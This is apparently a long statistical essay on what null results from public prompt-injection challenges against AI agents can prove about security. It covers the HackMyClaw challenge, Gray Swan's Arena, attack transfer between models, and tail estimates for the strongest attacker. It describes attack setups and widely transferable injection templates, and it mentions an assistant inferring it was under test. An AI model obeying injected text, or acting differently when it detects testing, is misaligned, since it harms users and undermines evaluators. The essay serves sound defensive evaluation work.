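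Developers sometimes mix units, such as prompts and responses, without noticing. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, or 1.2%. The testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640, but the card did not give the number of harmful responses. Users receive responses, so the rate that matters to them is the share of responses that are harmful, which could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

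Even the lowest bound, 0.05%, would allow an average of 500 successes in a million attempts. The true rate may be far lower, but the organiser would need three million independent failures to bring the bound down to one in a million.

### A crowd with a few experts

The bound describes an average over everyone who took part, and very different crowds can have the same average. Suppose a share f of potential entrants are experts who each succeed with probability s, and the rest never succeed. An entrant drawn at random succeeds with probability fs, so N entrants all fail with probability

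(1 − fs)^N.

If one entrant in 1,000 is an expert who succeeds half the time, fs is 0.0005, and the chance that 2,000 entrants all fail is 37%. If only one in 10,000 is an expert, that chance is about 90%.

A crowd without any experts, in which every person has the same 0.05% chance of success, would also fail completely 37% of the time. The null result therefore can't distinguish the two crowds. The upper bound of 0.15% per person doesn't help either, because the average success rate of both crowds is well below it. The difference matters a great deal to the defender, because an expert succeeds in half of all tries and a member of the uniform crowd in one of 2,000.

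To rule out such experts at the usual 5% level, a challenge needs about 3/(fs) entrants, where f is the fraction of attackers who are experts and s is the chance that an expert succeeds. If s is 50%, that is 6,000 entrants when experts are one in 1,000, and 60,000 when they are one in 10,000. This assumes that entrants are a random sample of the attackers the claim covers, which is doubtful if experts would rather spend their time on other work.

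Recruiting experts directly takes far fewer people. If five people who could each break a vulnerable system half the time try independently, the chance that all five fail is about 3%. Their failure is therefore considerably stronger evidence that a system can withstand attackers of that ability than the failure of 2,000 people of unknown skill. It is hard to know that the five are that good, but an organiser could check by first giving them a system with a known weakness.

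### How much the prior decides

After HackMyClaw, someone who already had good reason to think Fiu was breakable should still be more confident of it than someone who had good reason to doubt it. By Bayes's theorem, a person's odds on a hypothesis after seeing evidence are their earlier odds multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is under that hypothesis than under the alternative. For example, the hypothesis might be that there are experts who succeed half the time, and the alternative that nobody can break the system. A null result is certain if nobody can break the system. If such experts exist and are one in 1,000, the probability of a null result is 37%, so the odds that they exist fall to 37% of what they were.

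| Belief beforehand that such experts exist | Afterwards, if they would be one in 1,000 | Afterwards, if they would be one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 9% |
| 50% | 27% | 48% |
| 90% | 77% | 89% |

In the right-hand column, 2,000 failures barely change anyone's beliefs. Someone who knew that veganmosfet had reported injecting another assistant that ran on the same model should probably have started nearer the bottom row than the top, although that assistant was configured differently.

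The prior also matters when the unknown is a rate rather than a yes-or-no question. A common choice is the Beta(a, b) distribution, which represents a belief about as strong as having already seen a successes and b failures. After n more failures it becomes Beta(a, b + n), with an average of a/(a + b + n). If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, a and b are both 1, and after n failures the rate has a 95% chance of being below about 3/(n + 1), which is almost the same bound as the rule of three.

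*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the choice of prior can change the upper bound. In its example, a new contrast agent for X-rays caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But suppose a doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, at 0.15%, and is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. With the same patient data, the upper bound then falls to 0.11%.

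Choosing a prior meant to express ignorance does not solve the problem. Statisticians have proposed several, and Winkler and colleagues find that they give very different results when there are no successes. With 3,000 effective attempts on Fiu, the uniform prior gives an upper bound of 0.10%, and another standard choice, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives 0.06%. Both also put half their initial probability on success rates above 50%, although nobody believed a stranger's email to Fiu was that likely to succeed. Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on what is known beforehand, which seems right, as long as people with different priors can see how the answer changes.

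They also warn against treating the upper bound as an estimate. With the uniform prior and 3,000 effective attempts, the average rate is 0.03%, a third of the bound. An insurer calculating an expected loss should use the average, while an owner who wants to be reasonably sure of staying under a limit needs the bound.

How much a null result must lower the odds that a system is unsafe depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur lets L be the harm from releasing an unsafe system divided by the harm from unnecessarily delaying a safe one, and O the prior odds that the system is unsafe. Release is worthwhile if the odds after the test are at most 1/L, so the null result must multiply the prior odds by 1/(LO) or less. If releasing an unsafe system is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one and the prior odds are even, the test must reduce the odds at least a hundredfold.

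The number of tests this takes depends on how rare the failures are. In Kaur's example, the safe system fails half as often as the unsafe one. Shifting the odds a hundredfold toward the safe system takes 915 clean tests if the unsafe system's failure rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. HackMyClaw's 6,000 emails would be more than enough for the 1% case even if only half of them counted, but too few for the 0.1% case even if all of them did. Kaur uses these figures to argue against dismissing clean results altogether, and the argument is convincing for common failures.

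A test that better separates unsafe systems from acceptable ones needs far fewer repetitions. Kaur imagines a campaign that would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If it fails once, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (0.9 divided by 0.1). A fixed set of prompts would need roughly 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much in the 0.1% case. Kaur's success rates are illustrative, and an organiser could only justify such figures by trying the campaign on systems already known to be unsafe or acceptable.

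### What engineers found when they tried to prove very low failure rates

Engineers who write software for aircraft and nuclear plants met this problem decades ago. Aviation requirements can call for a failure probability of about one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated that a system that only just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours before it failed. Seeing one failure in testing would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

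A possible shortcut is to repair each fault as testing reveals it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, fixing the first few faults reduced the failure rate per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. But the fitted trend implied that 23 faults had to be removed before the program met the requirement, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining faults rarely cause a failure.

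Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. For an observer with almost no prior knowledge, the probability that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a clean record has an even chance of lasting as long again and a smaller chance of lasting longer than that. If the first 6,000 emails sent to Fiu were independent, the equivalent calculation for attempts, with a uniform prior, gives about a 50% chance that another 6,000 like them would all fail and a 0.6% chance that another million would all fail.

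Better prior knowledge can raise these figures, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer sees 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of lasting a million. With the prior they examine, the observer must already have given it a 46% chance before the test. They also point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired version requires another long run without failure. The same applies to an assistant whose owner changes its prompt or model after a challenge.

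Testing works for more modest targets. The target for one safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. About 46,000 independent tests without failure would support that with 99% confidence. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied what happens when an assessor slightly doubts that the tests are independent. They used conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement of the assessor's beliefs and finds the lowest confidence compatible with it. If the assessor sees a 5% chance that successes cluster together, confidence in the system at first rises with each clean test, then peaks and falls towards zero.

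A simplified example with Fiu makes this surprising result easier to believe. Suppose an observer gives a 60% chance that Fiu is good and leaks to one attack in 20,000, and a 35% chance that it is weak and leaks to one in 100. The remaining 5% covers the possibility that Fiu is weak but something in the set-up makes every attack fail, such as Fiu no longer reading its mail. After 6,000 failures, the observer's confidence that Fiu is good has risen to about 90%, because a weak assistant reading its mail would almost certainly have leaked by then. After 60,000 failures, it has fallen to 37%. Even a good assistant would probably have leaked at least once in that many attempts, so the observer should start to suspect that Fiu isn't reading its mail.

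The fall depends on assuming that the system cannot be perfect. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which the problem is much smaller if the assessor gives some probability to there being no faults at all. Allowing for that possibility is reasonable for a short program that someone has checked line by line, but harder to justify for a language model. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, have since extended the conservative approach from bounds on the failure rate to a lower bound on the probability that the software will keep working, which an owner usually cares about more.

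### Attackers do not choose inputs at random

Littlewood and Strigini emphasise that the reliability calculations need tests that resemble actual use. Engineers can often create such tests for a machine. For an autopilot, they can record the conditions that aircraft meet and draw tests from them in the same proportions. But an attacker deliberately searches for inputs that cause failure, so an input that is extremely rare in the tests may be the only one the attacker sends.

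Suppose one email in 100,000 of the kind a crowd writes would make Fiu leak its file. There is a 94% chance that 6,000 independent emails would all fail. Someone who builds a copy of Fiu and finds an email that works can then send it to the real Fiu with a success rate close to 100%. The crowd's success rate is still 0.001%, well within the bound of 0.05%.

Kaur states the general result that a clean record on inputs drawn from one distribution puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless some further assumption connects the two. However many tests there are, the failures may all lie in a region that the tests almost never reach and the attacker always uses. A larger crowd of the same kind tightens the bound for that crowd, but not for the attacker.

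The connecting assumption is hard to check. Kaur compared two standard sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the attack sets resembled one another over three times as much as they resembled the queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary use. A comparison with real attacks would be more relevant, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. HackMyClaw is somewhat better than a fixed set of prompts because people wrote the emails themselves and were trying to win. The emails are probably a fair sample of what curious strangers send when an attempt takes a few minutes. To say anything about an attacker who spends a month, a defender also needs to know how much better the best attackers are than the crowd.

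## Measuring how unevenly attacking skill is spread

HackMyClaw cannot show how much better its best participants were than the rest, because everyone scored zero. Comparing attackers requires a challenge in which some of them succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, where thousands of attacks succeeded. Gray Swan ran it for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes.

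### A challenge that attackers often won

Participants chose a scenario and one of 13 models, whose names Gray Swan hid. In each scenario, an AI agent was partway through an ordinary job, such as sorting email or fixing a bug, and the participant wrote part of an email, web page or file that the agent would read. Participants could see the whole conversation so far and knew which harmful action the agent had to take. They also saw the agent's response, so they could revise their text and try again. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final message gave its user no hint of what had happened.

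After Gray Swan removed exact duplicates, 271,588 attempts by 464 people remained. Of those attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants asked for a verdict on about a quarter of their attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded, so the success rate depends heavily on whether exploratory attempts are counted.

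Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, because real attackers rarely know so much about the conversation. That seems right for a stranger's email, but someone who spends a month on one target, with a private copy to practise on, could know nearly as much and make more attempts than most participants did.

### Activity, success and skill

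The top 50 participants, about 11% of the total, accounted for about 88% of the attempts and about the same share of the successes. A small number of people therefore had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues also take the figures as a sign that these people were skilled, but the figures don't show that they were more skilled than the other participants.

If the same 50 people lead in both attempts and successes, they made about 239,000 attempts and had about 7,600 successes, while the other 414 people made about 32,600 attempts and had about 1,040 successes. Both groups would then have succeeded in 3.2% of their attempts. The average leader would have had about 150 successes in about 4,800 attempts, and the average person outside the top 50 about 2.5 successes in 79 attempts.

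Activity is how much someone attacks, and success is how many attacks work. Skill is the chance of success against a given target with a given number of tries. The Arena's figures show that activity and success were both very unevenly spread, but not how unevenly skill was spread. The leaders may have been much more skilled than the rest but lowered their success rate by spending more of their attempts on the hardest models. Measuring the spread of skill would require comparing people on the same targets.

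An earlier study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), measured skill separately. About 15% of its participants produced about 80% of its 38,961 attacks on language models. The researchers also used a second model to score how harmless the responses were, and estimated each person's effectiveness from the lowest scores they obtained. Such a score gives some information about skill even when an attack doesn't succeed, but HackMyClaw didn't have one.

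What counts as a successful attack also depends on the judge. In Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming challenge of March and April 2025, some participants satisfied the automated judges without doing what the scenario required. One participant, who had to make an agent speak French against its instructions, only got it to repeat a single French word that looks almost English. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the report on that challenge, classes such cases as false positives. Finding them takes ingenuity, but not the kind that would help an attacker with a task such as stealing a file.

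Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws, produce similarly uneven results. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023) reports that only a small fraction of hunters find a substantial number of flaws. On the platform studied in *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018), one person had disclosed more than 23,000 cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in the browsers of a website's visitors. Someone who reports that many flaws of one type has probably automated the search, so the count may reflect a good program and persistence more than an exceptional ability to break a difficult site.

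The same study found that a log-normal distribution fitted the number of flaws found per hunter slightly better than a power law. A log-normal distribution tends to arise when many factors multiply, such as knowledge, free time and good tools. Both distributions put a few people far ahead of everyone else, but a power law makes extremely productive people more common, so the choice between them mainly affects predictions about the best hunter.

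Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 bounty programmes on HackerOne and found that each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. The total number of bugs found rose more than proportionately with the number of researchers. They theorise that each person brings a different mix of skills and habits of thought, and so finds bugs that others miss. If that is right, hunters' skills differ in kind as well as level, and even the best hunter would miss some bugs that others find. The evidence is not conclusive, because programmes with many bugs or good pay may also attract more researchers.

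The rate of discovery also fell after each launch, roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since the programme began. When a programme was ten times as old, it received reports at about 40% of the earlier rate. Maillart and colleagues attribute the decline partly to researchers leaving for newer programmes. A long quiet period may therefore mean that the skilled researchers have left.

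### Strong attacks and weak ones

Another way to study the spread of skill is to compare the attacks themselves. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and reran them on all the models that could process them. They then measured how often attacks that had worked against one model also worked against another.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Number of attacks | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
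|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% when repeated | 44% to 81% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was the easiest target in this experiment, and 53% of all the attacks succeeded against it. Those attacks also worked against most of the other vulnerable models, but none succeeded in 276 attempts against Opus 4.5. By the rule of three, that result gives an upper bound of about 1.1% on their success rate against Opus 4.5, or somewhat more if many of the attacks resembled one another.

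If attacks differed only in strength and models only in resistance, an attack that beats one model would also beat every less resistant one. The table roughly follows this pattern. The lowest success rate in the range for the Opus attacks, 44%, is slightly below their rate on Opus itself. That would not happen if the pattern held exactly, but with only 44 attacks, a gap that small could easily be chance. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found a similar pattern among models from 2025 and suggests using transferability as a rough measure of an attack's strength.

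Other results fit a single scale less well. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the most vulnerable model during the competition, but in the transfer experiment 45% of the attacks succeeded against it, a smaller share than against Qwen3 VL or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Many of the successful attacks on it in the competition came from scenarios in which it operated a graphical interface, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded. In the 2025 challenge, models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, so an attack's chance of success depended on who developed the model as well as on how resistant the model was.

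The pattern may also be exaggerated because participants could develop an attack on an easy model and then try it on a harder one. Some attacks that beat Opus 4.5 may therefore have worked on other models because their authors had perfected them there. A single scale still seems a fair first approximation, since the complete failure of the Qwen attacks on Opus would otherwise be hard to explain. It also suggests that a crowd can send thousands of weak attacks without testing how a resistant model would handle a strong one.

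A few people wrote the most widely applicable attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical texts that had succeeded in at least three scenarios. Four of the groups came from one person each, and the fifth came from nine people. The largest group contained 63 attacks built on one template, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Each group has one author partly because of the grouping method, since texts that differ by only a few words are likely to have the same author. Other participants might have found the same idea eventually. But the reach of the largest template is impressive however the researchers grouped the texts, and the Arena would have seemed considerably safer without its author.

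### Why HackMyClaw had no successes

At the Arena's success rate of 0.5% per attempt for Opus 4.5, HackMyClaw's 6,000 attempts would have produced 30 successes on average. If each attempt had independently had that chance, the probability of no successes would have been less than one in a trillion, so the two challenges must have differed in some way.

Success varied greatly between scenarios, which may be part of the explanation. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and succeeded about 60 times, yet 24 of the 37 scenarios in the competition's main rounds had no successes against it. If every scenario had been equally difficult and received the same number of attempts, only about seven would have had no successes by chance. HackMyClaw had only one scenario, which may have been hard. The comparison is inexact, however, because the competition's scenarios received only about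 320 attempts each on Opus 4.5 on average.

The challenges also differed in almost every other respect.

| Difference | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | HackMyClaw | Probable effect on success in HackMyClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Opus 4.5, with extended reasoning turned off | Opus 4.6 | Lower |
| Task | Cause an action related to the agent's job and usually conceal it | Obtain a file that the prompt expressly protected | Unclear, since the protection made it harder but nobody had to conceal anything |
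| Feedback | The agent's response to every attempt | None | Lower |
| Prize | $40,000 in total | $100, later $1,000 | Lower |
| Entrants | 464, averaging 585 attempts across all models | About 2,000, averaging three | Lower |
| Earlier attacks | Not visible to the agent | In the same batch and in the agent's memory | Probably lower |

These data can't separate the causes, because the model and the test conditions changed at once. Opus 4.6 may be far more resistant than its predecessor, or it might have lost just as often under the Arena's conditions. Kaur points out that a measured success rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as the model, so changing any of those conditions changes the rate even if the model stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore warn against comparisons like this one between 0.5% and zero.

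The 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge shows that the number of participants explains little about a contest's results. Almost 2,000 people took part, about as many as in HackMyClaw. They competed for $171,800 and succeeded more than 62,000 times in about 1.8 million attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that all 22 models failed repeatedly in every kind of task. The average participant made about 900 attempts, 300 times as many as in HackMyClaw, and saw the models' responses. The models were also older, so the difference in results again has several possible explanations.

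Even within that one challenge, attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, while attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7%. Success rates can therefore differ nearly fivefold between tasks, although participants chose how to divide their effort.

### From effort to breaches

The number of attempts is a crude measure of an attacker's effort, since one attempt may take ten seconds and another a week. In the early 1990s, researchers in Sweden and Britain tried to measure security by the effort a breach required. Engineers can estimate the chance that a machine will run for a given number of hours without failing, and the researchers reasoned that they might similarly estimate the chance that a system will withstand a given amount of attacker effort.

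*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot at Chalmers University of Technology in which computer-engineering students attacked a network of 22 workstations in everyday use. Of the 22 students who came to the briefing, 13 submitted at least one report. The six who came to the final meeting had been the most productive. Activity was uneven even though the group was small and chosen for similar expertise.

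About two thirds of the attack methods were standard. Nine students used a known technique that required physical access to a workstation. All nine succeeded, and seven went on to gain control of the server. The time they needed varied considerably, in at least one case because a student knew the method existed but had to look up the details. Some students lost interest and did less once they controlled the server, disappointed that it had been so easy. Counting hours or attempts would therefore have understated their skill.

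Olovsson and colleagues could not find a way to combine these factors into one measure of effort. They had information about education and experience but did not know how to quantify it, and they did not try to measure ability. Computer time was similarly hard to count, because a student might spend an hour setting up a password-guessing program and then leave it running on many machines for a day.

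Later experiments led Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) to propose a more definite model in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*. In their model, attackers go through a learning phase, a standard attack phase and an innovative attack phase. They expect few successes while an attacker is learning, many more while the attacker applies known methods, and few again when the attacker has to invent something. In the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, so the chance of a breach in the next hour was the same however long it had been since the last one. If breaches occur at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of no breach in t hours is e^(−λt).

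The Arena results are roughly compatible with a constant rate, since successes against every model rose almost in proportion to attempts. But the count includes repeated successes in the same scenario, so it doesn't show that people kept finding new weaknesses at a steady pace.

The three phases may also apply to HackMyClaw. Someone who sends three emails is either still learning or trying well-known methods, which developers train their models against. If Opus 4.6 resists all of those methods, only attacks from the innovative phase could succeed, and 2,000 short visits may include hardly any such attacks. Jonsson and Olovsson did not study language models, so this is only a plausible extension of their hypothesis.

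### Estimating skill and difficulty together

Examiners have long had to compare people who answered different questions. They use item response models, which estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of results. The simplest of these, the Rasch model, can be applied to attackers by giving attacker i a skill θᵢ and target j a difficulty bⱼ. The probability that an attempt succeeds is then

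P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − bⱼ))).

An attacker whose skill equals the target's difficulty succeeds half the time, and each additional unit of skill multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

Suppose Ana and Ben each succeed in 5 of 100 attempts, Ana against a target of difficulty 6 and Ben against one of difficulty 3. The model gives Ana a skill of about 3 and Ben a skill of about 0, so Ana would succeed about half the time against Ben's target.

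The analyst estimates the targets' difficulties from people who attack more than one. A target gets a higher difficulty estimate if the same people do worse against it than against other targets, and a person gets a higher skill estimate if they do better than others against the same target. The analyst looks for the skills θ and difficulties b that make the record of successes and failures most probable. Only the differences between skill and difficulty affect the result, so the analyst has to fix a zero point, for example at the average skill. The method fails if two groups of attackers never share a target, because nothing then connects their scores.

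The basic model also treats skill as fixed and attempts as independent once skill and difficulty are known. Public challenges tend to violate these assumptions, because attackers learn as they go, copy one another's ideas and choose which targets to attack. A single number also can't represent someone who is excellent against one developer's models and poor against another's. The Arena's transfer experiment avoids the problem of attackers choosing their targets, because the researchers ran the same attacks on every model able to process them. An analyst could estimate each attack's strength from the results, much as exam results are used to estimate a student's ability. But all those attacks had already succeeded somewhere, so the results would reveal little about ordinary failed attempts.

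When every attack fails, there is no best finite estimate of the target's difficulty, because a higher difficulty always makes that result more probable. HackMyClaw's emails also can't show how skilled their senders were. To measure that, the organiser would have needed the same people to attack a second, weaker assistant whose difficulty was already known. Kaur calls this kind of check a positive control. It can mislead if the real target infers that it is being tested, as Fiu did, and behaves differently as a result.

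Such a check could have made HackMyClaw much more informative. Suppose it had shown that all participants had a skill of 0. If the 6,000 attempts were independent, the upper bound of 0.05% on their success rate would put Fiu's difficulty at 7.6 or more. An attacker with a skill of 6 might still succeed in up to 17% of attempts. If all participants had instead had a skill of 3, the same null result would put Fiu's difficulty at 10.6 or more, and the same attacker would succeed in at most about 1% of attempts. The 17% and 1% figures assume that the model's curve still holds for an attacker far more skilled than anyone in the test.

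## Estimating the strongest attacker from those observed

HackMyClaw drew about 2,000 people, but an assistant in wide use might eventually face a million. The best of a million attackers will probably be better than the best of 2,000, and how much better depends on how quickly attackers become rarer as skill increases. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and of values beyond a high threshold, is the usual tool for estimating this difference. Hydrologists use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. To apply it to attackers, a defender needs to measure how close each one came to succeeding, and HackMyClaw did not produce that measurement.

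### How the best attacker improves as the crowd grows

Let F(w) be the share of potential attackers whose skill is at most w. If N attackers are independent draws from this distribution, the best of them has skill w or less only when all N do, so

P(best ≤ w) = F(w)^N.

Among N attackers, the best one's skill is roughly the level that one attacker in N exceeds. Pruszczyk and Schehr (2026) calculate this level for several distributions in *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*. If skill is normally distributed, the level grows roughly as the square root of ln N. If skill is exponential, with a share e^(−x) of attackers above x, it grows as ln N. If skill follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, with a share 1/x² above x, it grows as √N.

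The table compares a crowd of 2,000 attackers, the size of HackMyClaw's, with a crowd of a million. The strength of the best attacker varies by chance from crowd to crowd, so the table also gives the range that contains the best of 2,000 in 90% of crowds.

| Distribution of skill | Expected best of 2,000 | 90% range for the best of 2,000 | Expected best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9985 to 0.99997 | 0.999999 |
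| Normal, in standard deviations above the mean | 3.4 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Exponential, in scale units | 8.2 | 6.5 to 10.6 | 14.4 |
| Pareto with exponent 2, in multiples of the lowest skill | 79 | 26 to 197 | 1,772 |

A crowd 500 times as large therefore adds about 1.4 standard deviations to the best attacker's skill if skill is normally distributed, and 6.2 scale units if it is exponentially distributed. If skill follows the Pareto distribution, the larger crowd multiplies the best attacker's skill by 22.

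The Rasch model, in which each extra unit of skill multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, can convert these differences into chances of success. Suppose one unit in the table equals one unit of Rasch skill, and the best of 2,000 attackers has a 1% chance of success per attempt. The best of a million would then have a chance of about 4% if skill is normally distributed and about 83% if it is exponentially distributed, and would be practically certain to succeed if it follows a Pareto distribution.

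The four distributions illustrate a general result, which plays much the same role for maxima as the central limit theorem does for averages. Take the maximum of a large sample, subtract a suitable typical value and divide by a suitable spread. If the result settles into a stable distribution as the sample grows, that distribution must belong to one of three families:

- the Gumbel family, with P(maximum ≤ y) = e^(−e^(−y)), for tails that fall faster than any power of x, such as the normal and the exponential;
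- the Fréchet family, with P(maximum ≤ y) = e^(−y^(−α)) for positive y, for tails that fall as a power of x, such as the Pareto;
- the Weibull family, with P(maximum ≤ y) = e^(−|y|^α) for negative y, for distributions with a hard upper limit, such as the uniform.

Knowing the extreme-value family does little to narrow the estimate at realistic crowd sizes. The log-normal distribution, which fitted the output of bug hunters slightly better than a power law did, belongs to the Gumbel family. But if the logarithm of skill has a standard deviation of 2, the skill level that one attacker in N exceeds rises about 19-fold as N grows from 2,000 to a million, almost as much as under the Pareto distribution.

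Attackers who copy one another are not independent draws. For a series in which only nearby values are correlated, Pruszczyk and Schehr group neighbours into blocks and treat each block as one draw. If 2,000 participants shared enough ideas to amount to only 200 independent ones, the expected maximum under an exponential distribution would fall by 2.3 units. Such overlap affects this estimate less than it affects an average success rate, because the expected maximum depends only on the logarithm of the number of draws.

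### Fitting the tail

Nobody knows the whole distribution of attacking skill, but an estimate of the strongest attacker needs only its tail, the part that holds its rare, extreme values. The usual method is to choose a high threshold u and keep only the values above it. For a wide range of distributions, the amount X by which a value exceeds a high enough threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

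P(X > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets how far typical values lie above the threshold u. The shape parameter ξ determines how fast the tail thins out. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail, and a ξ of zero gives an exponential one. With a negative ξ, the distribution ends at u − σ/ξ, so no member of the population can exceed that point, however many people an organiser recruits.

A finite endpoint below a defence's difficulty would therefore mean that no crowd of this kind could ever break the defence. But whether the endpoint is finite depends on the sign of ξ, which is hard to estimate. Suppose an organiser could measure the skill of 2,000 attackers and found that 20 of them exceed u, by 0.5 units on average. Anyone more than 3 units above u can break the defence, and nobody has succeeded. Three values of ξ, all compatible with the average of 0.5, have very different implications.

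| Shape ξ | Chance that all 20 fail | Attackers in a million who could succeed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 100% | 0 |
| 0 | 95% | 25 |
| 0.2 | 81% | 102 |

Neither the failure of all 20 nor their measured skills help much to choose between the rows. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) quotes a result that, in large samples, the standard error of the estimated shape ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of values above the threshold. With 20 values and a true ξ of zero, the standard error is 0.22, which is more than the difference between neighbouring rows. Estimating ξ to within ±0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 380 values above the threshold. If the threshold is at the top 1%, the organiser would have to measure about 38,000 attackers.

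A lower threshold gives more data, but a larger share of it comes from ordinary attackers, whose skills may follow a different curve. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing the threshold. They suggest keeping at least 20 or so values, and a smaller fraction of the values in larger samples. If the generalized Pareto distribution holds above one threshold, it also holds above any higher one, with the same ξ. One check is therefore to raise the threshold and estimate ξ again. If the estimate keeps changing, that is a sign the threshold is still too low.

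Even a fit to perfect data can imply a limit that doesn't exist. The normal distribution has no upper end, and its tail approaches the exponential shape as the threshold rises, but so slowly that in practice a fit gives a negative ξ. With the approximation that Belzile and Davison describe, a threshold at the top 1% of a normal distribution gives a ξ of about −0.13 and an apparent ceiling 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. The same curve puts the one-in-a-million attacker at 4.4 standard deviations instead of the correct 4.8. Between six and seven people in a million are above 4.4, so a defender relying on this curve would underestimate the number of very strong attackers.

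Research on how long people can live faces the same difficulty, even with far better data. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is there a cap on longevity?* that the risk of death rises with age up to at least 105, so a generalized Pareto curve fitted mainly to people who died at around 100 always gives a maximum lifespan. But the risk seems to level off at about 109, and the best estimates from records of people who lived past 110 typically give no upper limit, although the data are also consistent with one as low as about 130 years.

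In Dutch records of almost 305,000 people who died at 92 or older, the estimated shape kept rising as the threshold rose, and Belzile and colleagues considered 102 the lowest reasonable threshold. Most of the records therefore didn't help estimate the limit, and including them would have made the estimate worse. Data from many casual attackers could mislead a defender in the same way, because it describes the wrong part of the distribution. The sample also has to be representative, so Belzile and colleagues reject a well-known list of the world's oldest people, and a collection of famous hacks would be unsuitable for estimating the strongest attacker.

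### Why a null result cannot supply the tail

HackMyClaw's results show only that each participant's best attempt fell short of the skill needed to break Fiu. Statisticians call an observation left-censored when they know only that its value lies below some limit. Lifespan studies routinely handle censored values, but they also have many exact ages and known limits. HackMyClaw had no exact values, and its limit, Fiu's difficulty, was unknown.

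For simplicity, we assume that anyone whose skill exceeds the difficulty b succeeds. The probability that all 2,000 participants fail is F(b)^2000. As a function of b, this is the likelihood, and the usual estimate of b is the value that maximizes it. If skill is normally distributed, everyone would fail 7% of the time at a difficulty of 3 standard deviations above the mean, 94% of the time at 4, and more than 99.9% of the time at 5. The likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as b increases and never reaches a maximum.

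The shape of the tail is even harder to estimate, because any combination of σ and ξ fits a null result equally well if the difficulty is high enough. The result supports only the rule-of-three bound, that at most about 0.15% of such people could have succeeded. Among a million such people, the number able to succeed could be anywhere from zero to about 1,500.

The Rasch model fails on such a record too. *An alternative application of Rasch analysis* notes that one common procedure for estimating Rasch skills and difficulties has to remove every person and item with a perfect or zero score. Applied to HackMyClaw, it would remove every participant and the only target.

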